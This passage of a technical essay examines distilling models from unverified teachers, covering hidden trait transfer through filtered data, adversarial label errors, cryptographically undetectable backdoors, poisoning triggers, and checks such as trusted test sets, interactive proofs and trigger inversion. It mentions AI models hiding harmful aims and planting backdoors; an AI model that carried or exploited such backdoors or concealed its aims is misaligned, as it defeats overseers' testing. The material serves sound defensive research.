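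Tang and colleagues looked for smaller effects by running thousands of students with varied settings. They counted how many showed the preference more strongly than every control student:

| Teacher and student | Share above every control | Median gain among those, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 |
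| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

All four counts were well above chance, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. The gains are much smaller without one, and the medians exclude failed runs. Feng and colleagues also report weak transfer between different base models.

Ordinary prose can transfer a preference from one model family to another more effectively than numbers can. In what Draganov and colleagues call phantom transfer, a teacher that favors, for example, the United Kingdom answers general instructions, and a filter removes every answer that mentions the country. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that such data transfers biases between families like Gemma and GPT. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) also reports that transfer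 between models is possible when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. According to Feng and colleagues, later work attributes this to faint traces of the preference left in the text, which a student of any family could pick up.

Someone who distils Claude or GPT into an open model normally starts from a different base model than the teacher's, but this isn't certain when the teacher is unverified. If a reseller secretly serves a small open model, as Zhang and colleagues suspected of some GPT-5 endpoints, the student may start from the same weights as its real teacher. A fine-tuned relative of the teacher may also be similar enough for traits to pass. In Blank and colleagues' tests on two versions of OLMo 3, a vector from either version helped predict the other's numbers, though less well than the other's own vector did.

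### Why filtering the data isn't enough

A trainer might argue as follows:

1. The filter removed everything that refers to the trait.
2. A student can learn a trait only from data that refer to it.
3. The student therefore can't have learned the trait.

For numbers, the first premise is about as true as filtering can make it. Blank and colleagues had a language model flag any list with a possible link to cats, including a 9 for their nine lives or character codes that spell the word. The premise is much less secure for prose. In phantom transfer, even filters that used language models told which bias to look for failed. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* could nevertheless recover the topic from simple numerical representations of the text, so the filters had missed traces of it.

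Filtering the text works even less well if the student trains on the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues used teachers that were each biased toward an animal. In passages that never mentioned that animal, words related to it were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were for the original model. Leaving 43 animal names out of the loss sharply reduced the transfer of the bias but didn't eliminate it.

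The second premise is false when teacher and student share a base model. To control the meaning of the text, Gisler and colleagues had their teachers, copies of GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrase sentences about subjects such as microscopes, and a second model rejected unfaithful paraphrases. Students of a teacher that loved dolphins named the dolphin 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The gain was 11.1 points for eagles and 2 to 3 for elephants and wolves, while the result for owls could have been chance. When the sentences insulted dolphins or eagles, the gains were 18.1 and 12.8 points, so even text that contradicts a preference can transmit it.

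Simple statistics may not reveal the signal either. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish numbers generated by a teacher with a preference for pandas from those generated by the control, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance.

In Gisler and colleagues' study, the biased teacher wrote the paraphrases, so the result doesn't show that paraphrasing is useless as a defence. A trainer would use another model, whose wording would replace the teacher's. This should weaken a signal that depends on the teacher's choice of words, but a signal in the meaning would survive a faithful paraphrase, and the second model might have preferences of its own. Rewording the prompts may also help. Gisler and colleagues cite a finding by Schrodi and colleagues that transfer fell when the student's prompts were worded differently from the teacher's.

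The argument also depends on the trainer knowing which trait to look for. The researchers knew because they had planted it. A trainer with an unverified teacher can filter out suspected traits, but others will remain, much as an agreement filter keeps a teacher's consistent misconceptions. Allowing only numbers avoids the need to name a trait, but few trainers could use such data, and the cat and owl preferences passed through numbers.

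## What can be checked without seeing the teacher's weights

A trainer who can't see the teacher's weights can still ask it questions and compare its answers with ones known to be correct. How much this reveals depends on how rare the failures are and on who chose the questions.

### What a random sample can show

If a teacher fails on a share $p$ of inputs and the trainer checks $n$ inputs drawn at random, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. When $p$ is 0.1 per cent, 3,000 checks all pass only about 5 per cent of the time. A trainer who sees no failure in 3,000 checks can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. In general, the upper limit is roughly $3/n$ when no check fails. One failure in 3,000 checks raises the limit to about 0.16 per cent, and five raise it to 0.35 per cent.

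A teacher that fails on one input in a million will pass 3,000 randomly chosen checks 99.7 per cent of the time. Ruling out that failure rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about three million such checks without a failure.

The upper limit on the failure rate applies only to inputs like those in the sample, and only while the teacher stays the same. Testing a suspect subject separately takes far fewer checks than sampling general traffic, but it only helps with failures that someone has thought of. Questions about one company might make up a millionth of general traffic, but 300 checks on such questions without a failure put the failure rate for that company below 1 per cent.

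### When someone chooses the errors

Random errors in a teacher's labels slow a student down, but with enough data it can still learn the right rule. Errors that someone has chosen are much harder to overcome. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, studied a learner that receives a genuine example with probability $1-\beta$ and otherwise one that an adversary has made up, including the input. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below $\varepsilon$, whatever its data and computing power, unless

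$$\beta < \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon}$$

For a target error of 10 per cent, the limit is $0.1/1.1$, or about 9.1 per cent.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same data. Suppose there are four kinds of film review. Under rule 1, kinds A and B are positive. Under rule 2, B and C are. The trainer receives 2,200 examples:

| Kind of review | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
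|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 |
| B | 900 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 100 |
| D | 0 | 900 |

The adversary made up the negative As and the positive Cs if rule 1 is correct, or the positive As and the negative Cs if rule 2 is correct. In both cases, 200 of the 2,200 examples (9.1 per cent) are false. More data of the same kind wouldn't help a trainer tell which rule is correct, and a trainer who guesses the wrong one gets a student that misclassifies 10 per cent of genuine reviews.

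A student can still succeed when malicious errors are rarer. Kearns and Li showed that a student that fits a large enough sample about as well as possible will meet its target error rate if the rate of malicious errors is below a quarter of that target, or 2.5 per cent for a 10 per cent target. Finding a student that fits this well may take an impractical amount of computing.

If the trainer supplies the prompts, the teacher can't make up inputs, but it can still give wrong answers to selected prompts. Suppose two rules disagree on a tenth of all prompts, and the teacher answers a random half of those by one rule and the rest by the other. Whichever rule is right, the teacher is wrong on only 5 per cent of all prompts. But its answers don't show which rule is right, and a student that learns the wrong one will be wrong on 10 per cent.

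In nasty noise, an adversary sees the whole data set before deciding what to corrupt. In *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared it with Kearns and Li's malicious noise, where chance decides which examples the adversary may replace. Assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, they constructed problems where an efficient learner copes with malicious noise at a certain rate, but no efficient learner reaches even 51 per cent accuracy with nasty noise at a small fraction of that rate. Although these are specially built worst cases, they show that an error rate alone is a poor guide to the harm that a teacher shaped by an adversary can do.

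### What a few trusted examples add

In the film-review example, one trusted review of kind A or C is enough to determine which rule is right. If trusted reviews are drawn at random, a tenth are of these kinds, so 29 reviews give a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016), in *Learning from Untrusted Data*, developed this idea into a general model, semi-verified learning. The trainer has $n$ examples. A share $\alpha$ of them are genuine random draws from the distribution of interest, and the rest can be anything. The trainer also has a few verified examples. Learning then has two stages:

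1. The trainer uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidates, at least one of which is accurate.
2. The verified examples decide among the candidates.

If half the data are false, they can be a shifted copy of the genuine half, so a list of candidate answers needs at least two entries to guarantee that it includes the right one. For problems such as estimating an average, Charikar and colleagues proved that about $1/\alpha$ candidates are enough when a fraction $\alpha$ of the data are genuine, even if $\alpha$ is less than half.

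The number of verified examples needed to identify the right candidate grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Suppose one of $m$ candidates is right and each of the others is wrong on at least 10 per cent of inputs. After $k$ verified examples, the chance that at least one wrong candidate has made no mistakes is at most $m \times 0.9^k$. Getting this below 5 per cent takes 51 examples for 10 candidates, 73 for 100 and 94 for 1,000. In some settings, Charikar and colleagues need only one verified example.

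The guarantees are weaker for classification. In one example with a linear classifier, the guaranteed loss is no better than that of a model that predicts a 50 per cent probability for every input. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) reports that earlier algorithms produced inaccurate lists, which made the final choice inaccurate too.

The model also assumes that the genuine examples are a random sample of the whole task. This is true if a reseller sends a random share of requests to a substitute, but not if a teacher mislabels every sarcastic review, because then its correct answers include no sarcastic reviews. Trusted examples can reveal that problem, but a student can't learn the correct rule for sarcasm from the untrusted data.

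### Backdoors that testing can't find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy with a small set of known cases. But the company may have planted a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits in the requested amount.

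Their construction uses a digital signature, which involves two keys. Only someone with the secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the public key can check a signature. The company reads each input $x$ as a message $m$ followed by a possible signature $\sigma$, and adds a check to the clean classifier $h$:

$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } m\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

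Finding an input where $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ requires producing a valid signature. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient method can do this without the secret key, even with the model's weights, although the weights may reveal that the model contains a signature check. Past examples of such inputs don't help either, because a signature for one message isn't valid for another.

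A second construction hides the backdoor even from people who can read the weights. It applies to a simple type of network whose first layer has random weights. The company trains the network honestly on the client's data but draws the random weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. No efficient test can distinguish this network from an honest one. The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding the same secret vector to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out the vector and use the backdoor too.

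### What a student learns from such a teacher

The signature backdoor is very hard to find in a teacher, but it is also very unlikely to reach a student. Suppose a trainer without the secret key sends the queries $x_1, \dots, x_n$. The clean and backdoored teachers give different answers only if some query contains a valid signature. If signatures are $s$ bits long, each message has one valid signature and the trainer's inputs have random bits in that position, then

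$$\Pr\big[\tilde h(x_i) \ne h(x_i)\ \text{for some } i\big] \le n\,2^{-s}$$

For ten million queries and 256-bit signatures, this is less than one in $10^{70}$.

Choosing queries more cleverly makes no practical difference. Both teachers give the same answer to the first query, so the trainer chooses the same second query in either case, and the same reasoning applies to each later query. An efficient selection method that often reached a valid signature could be used to forge signatures, which secure schemes prevent. The training data are therefore almost certainly identical. If the trainer also uses the same starting weights and random numbers, the two students are identical too, and neither has the backdoor.

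The argument holds only if the two teachers agree exactly on every other input. Installing a backdoor by ordinary training can also slightly shift the teacher's probabilities on normal prompts, and students have learned backdoors from such shifts. The argument also doesn't cover Goldwasser and colleagues' second construction, because that network isn't an exact copy of a clean one with a check added. Its outputs look clean to anyone without the key, but this doesn't prove that a student trained on them wouldn't respond to the key.

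### When the attacker supplies the inputs

The argument also fails if the attacker can put signed inputs into the public data that the trainer sends to the teacher. The teacher then gives the attacker's answer to those inputs, and the student trains on it.

A student still can't learn to check signatures from such examples. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a short proof for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training data:

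1. Suppose training on labelled examples produces a model that responds to new triggers and ignores other inputs.
2. The training procedure has then learned, from examples, to recognise triggers.
3. If no efficient procedure can learn the rule that defines the triggers, no efficient training procedure can install it this way.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule decided which lists should make the model write a fixed phrase. In the easy version, the rule depended on one secret position in the list. In the hard version, it depended on a weighted sum of all 16 numbers with random secret weights. A "defender" model received as many labelled examples as the attacker used and tried to learn the rule. The figures are the ranges across the four models, in per cent, with 10,000 triggers in the training data:

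| Secret rule | Attacked model, training lists | Attacked model, new lists | Defender, new lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position | 90–94 | 86–94 | 85–93 |
| All 16 positions | 82–87 | 50–51 | 48–51 |

With the hard rule, the models memorised many of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. The hard rule worked for neither the attacker nor the defender, but the defender learned the easy rule nearly as well as the attacker installed it.

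An attacker who can supply inputs therefore does better with an ordinary trigger, such as a rare word. Signed inputs could also have something simpler in common, such as a long string of random characters, and the student might learn to respond to that. Kaneko's proof assumes the training inputs resemble the inputs on which the attacker later uses the backdoor, so it doesn't cover inputs designed around the secret key.

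### Getting an untrusted party to prove its claim

Another approach is to make the untrusted party do the hard work and prove the result. *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2021) introduced PAC ("probably approximately correct") verification, in which a prover proposes a model and a verifier with some labelled examples decides whether to accept it. The verifier should almost always accept a good model and reject a bad one, even if the prover lies.

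About 740 random labelled examples are enough to estimate a model's error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The model should also be nearly as good as the best one in a given class, which is harder to check. If the prover offers a model with 12 per cent error and claims that nothing in the class does much better, the verifier can't confirm this by testing that model alone.

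A verifier can sometimes check a prover's result with far fewer examples than learning would take. For one family of yes-or-no functions, the prover can request labels for inputs it chooses, while the verifier uses only random examples. But for another class of functions, verification takes nearly as many examples as learning.

*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) describes protocols in which a verifier delegates many queries to a prover but arranges them so that it can check some of the answers against examples it already knows. A trainer can use the same idea by hiding questions with known answers among ordinary prompts. If a teacher answers 5 per cent of prompts wrongly at random, a trainer who hides 50 such questions has a 92 per cent chance of catching at least one error. If the teacher answers only one prompt in 1,000 wrongly, the chance falls to about 5 per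 cent.

PAC verification needs a source of correct labels, and the prover has to follow the protocol. Commercial teachers don't offer this. *Refereed Learning* (2025) points out that most related work also checks whether someone ran a particular learning algorithm, not how well an opaque model performs when its training is unknown.

### A theorem about safe distillation

*Safe Distillation with a Powerful Untrusted AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, comes closer to distillation. It describes a game between a person with limited computing power and an AI with unlimited computing power. The person wants a copy of a trusted function $g$, which represents a human's judgement, and the AI builds the copy, $f$. Both functions take $n$ bits and return yes or no. Both also belong to a known class $G$, and each function in $G$ has a description of $n^2$ bits.

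1. Nature picks $g$ and one random input $x^*$, where a wrong answer would be catastrophic. The person knows neither.
2. The AI hands over $f$.
3. For a limited time, the person can query $g$, read the code of $f$ and question the AI.
4. The person then deploys $f$ with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs, and can no longer query $g$.

The person wins if the rule flags $x^*$ whenever $f(x^*) \ne g(x^*)$. The rule may flag at most 1 per cent of inputs when $f = g$ and the AI has been honest, so that the copy stays useful. By the theorem, the person can win with more than 98 per cent probability for large enough $n$.

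#### The set of consistent functions

The person first asks $g$ about a set $S$ of $n^3$ random inputs. Let $B$ be the set of all functions in $G$ that match every one of these answers. Nearly every function in $B$ must be close to $g$. A function that differs from $g$ on at least $1/n$ of all inputs matches all $n^3$ answers with probability at most

$$\Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{n^3} \approx e^{-n^2}$$

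$G$ contains at most $2^{n^2}$ functions, so the chance that any such function gets into $B$ is at most about $(2/e)^{n^2}$, which is tiny. All the functions in $B$ are close to $g$, so on most inputs nearly all of them give the same answer as $g$.

#### The interactive proof

The person can't list the functions in $B$, so they ask the AI how many there are and demand an interactive proof. The AI breaks the total into parts, and the person makes random choices and asks for further breakdowns until they can check what remains directly. The method encodes the counts so that a false total almost always leads to a false statement the person can catch.

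#### The flagging rule

For each input $x$, the person asks the AI to prove that more than 99 per cent of the functions in $B$ agree with $f$ on $x$. If the AI can't, or if it has ever cheated in a proof, the person flags $x$.

Suppose $B$ contains a million functions. If $f$ is right on $x^*$, at least 990,000 of them will usually agree with it. If $f$ is wrong, at most 10,000 will. The person picks a random filter that lets through one function in 100,000 and asks the AI for a function that passes the filter, belongs to $B$ and agrees with $f$ on $x^*$. If $f$ is right, about ten such functions exist on average, so the AI can almost certainly produce one. If $f$ is wrong, the average is at most 0.1, so a suitable function exists at most about 10 per cent of the time. The person can distinguish the two cases by repeating the test with new filters, and can check any function the AI produces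 by running it on $S$ and on $x^*$.

A correct copy passes the check on most inputs, so the person rarely flags it. A wrong answer at $x^*$ almost always fails the check, because nearly all of $B$ agrees with $g$ at $x^*$.

#### The post's own list of weaknesses

The post lists several improvements that the method would need before anyone could use it to make AI systems safe:

- The person shouldn't have to consult the AI during deployment. A later comment points out that the person can send all their random choices in advance, so that the AI needs to supply only one proof per input.
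- The AI shouldn't have to do extremely hard computations.
- The method should work even if the AI chooses $x^*$.
- It should handle more than one bad input, which the post suggests may be easy.
- Someone would have to build a competitive system this way and make sure that the result is safe.

The proof requires $x^*$ to be chosen at random, because the functions in $B$ can disagree with $g$ on a small share of inputs, and an AI that could choose $x^*$ would look for one of those inputs. The post builds on an earlier game by Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu, which also relies on a randomly chosen trigger. According to the post, the assumption that $g$ is simple is also questionable, since human values may be very complicated, although the rules for merely acceptable behaviour might be simpler.

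The number of questions is another obstacle. Under the proof's bound, a correct copy may be flagged on up to $100/n$ of inputs, so keeping this below 1 per cent takes an $n$ of about 10,000. The set $S$ then contains $n^3$, or a trillion, questions for a trusted human to answer. A tighter proof might need fewer, but the theorem shows only that such a scheme is possible in principle.

### When the target is the untrusted party

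In the theorem, the target $g$ is trusted and the builder of the copy is not. Black-box distillation from an unverified teacher reverses this, because the trainer builds the student and can trust that work, but the teacher may be wrong or altered.

The proof still holds if the teacher replaces $g$, but the result then guarantees only fidelity to the teacher. If the teacher labels a poisonous mushroom edible, a faithful student does too, and so do nearly all the functions in $B$, because they also match the teacher. The rule doesn't flag the mushroom because the functions largely agree.

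An unverified teacher can also violate the proof's assumption that $g$ is one fixed function. If the provider changes models while the trainer is collecting answers, $G$ may contain no function that matches all the answers, in which case $B$ is empty.

The trainer could define $B$ by a trusted check set instead of the teacher's answers, but the set would have to be so large that the trainer would hardly need the teacher. A thousand yes-or-no answers carry at most 1,000 bits of information, while identifying one function takes up to $n^2$ bits, or 100 million when $n$ is 10,000. With only a thousand answers, the functions left in $B$ would probably disagree on many inputs, and the rule would flag too many inputs to be useful.

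### Practical checks, from strongest to weakest

#### Answers that a program can verify

Some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. If a teacher factors 8,633 as 89 × 97, one multiplication confirms the answer. A program can check every training example this way, so the limits of sampling don't apply. The check also works regardless of which model gave the answer or why. However, an example with a correct answer can still contain flawed reasoning or pass on one of the teacher's traits.

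#### A trusted check set

When no program can judge the teacher's answers, a set of questions with trusted answers gives the best estimate of the teacher's accuracy. The questions should be a random sample from the task the student will perform.

Testing several students on the same set weakens the guarantee. A student that fails on 0.1 per cent of inputs has a 5 per cent chance of passing 3,000 checks without a failure. If a trainer tests 20 such students and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64 per cent. Reducing this to 5 per cent takes a set of about 6,000 checks. It is simpler to keep part of the set unused until the trainer has chosen a final student.

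The trainer should test the teacher to see whether its answers are worth using, and also test the student, because the teacher's results don't show what the student learned from those answers.

#### Agreement among unrelated teachers

Comparing two teachers' answers can set a minimum error rate for the less accurate one, even without an answer key. If they disagree on 20 per cent of questions that each have one right answer, at least one of them is wrong on at least 10 per cent of all the questions.

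Agreement between teachers is weaker evidence because they can share mistakes. Suppose two teachers are each wrong on 10 per cent of multiple-choice questions with four options. If their mistakes are independent, only about 0.4 per cent of the answers they agree on are wrong. If half of each teacher's mistakes are shared, the figure is 5.6 per cent. A trainer can't distinguish these cases from agreement alone, and tests of model identity reveal only some of the links between teachers.

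#### Inspecting the student

The trainer has the student's weights, so they can use methods that are impossible with a black-box teacher. One is trigger inversion, which searches for inputs that make a model produce a suspicious output. Kaneko used an existing tool, Piccolo, on backdoors that activated only when several secret strings were all present. A defender could use the results to reconstruct triggers of up to eight strings, although for triggers of three or more strings, reconstruction needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed.

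The test was easier than a real case because Kaneko already knew which response the search should find. A trainer who doesn't know what a backdoor would make the student do has to guess, so finding nothing is weak evidence that the student is clean. Comparing the student with the base model it was trained from can help, since it shows which behaviours are new, whether or not anyone intended them.

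Inspecting the student may also reveal something about the teacher. *Incriminating Misaligned AI Models*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, suggests that a less capable student might inherit a teacher's harmful aims but be worse at hiding them. This idea still needs testing. A related Redwood post, *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation*, considers using distillation to remove such aims from a model but says it is "quite tricky" to judge how well this would work.

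A trainer can try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analysed smoothing, which averages the model's answers over several copies of an input, each with different random noise added. Smoothing works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who knows the noise level can use a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the model less accurate.

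Further training may also weaken a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone who writes a model's weights can make the backdoor immune to it. A black-box teacher supplies only answers, so it can't do this to a student, but the maker of the student's base model can. Many trainers start from downloaded weights, which could contain a backdoor that no question to the teacher would reveal.
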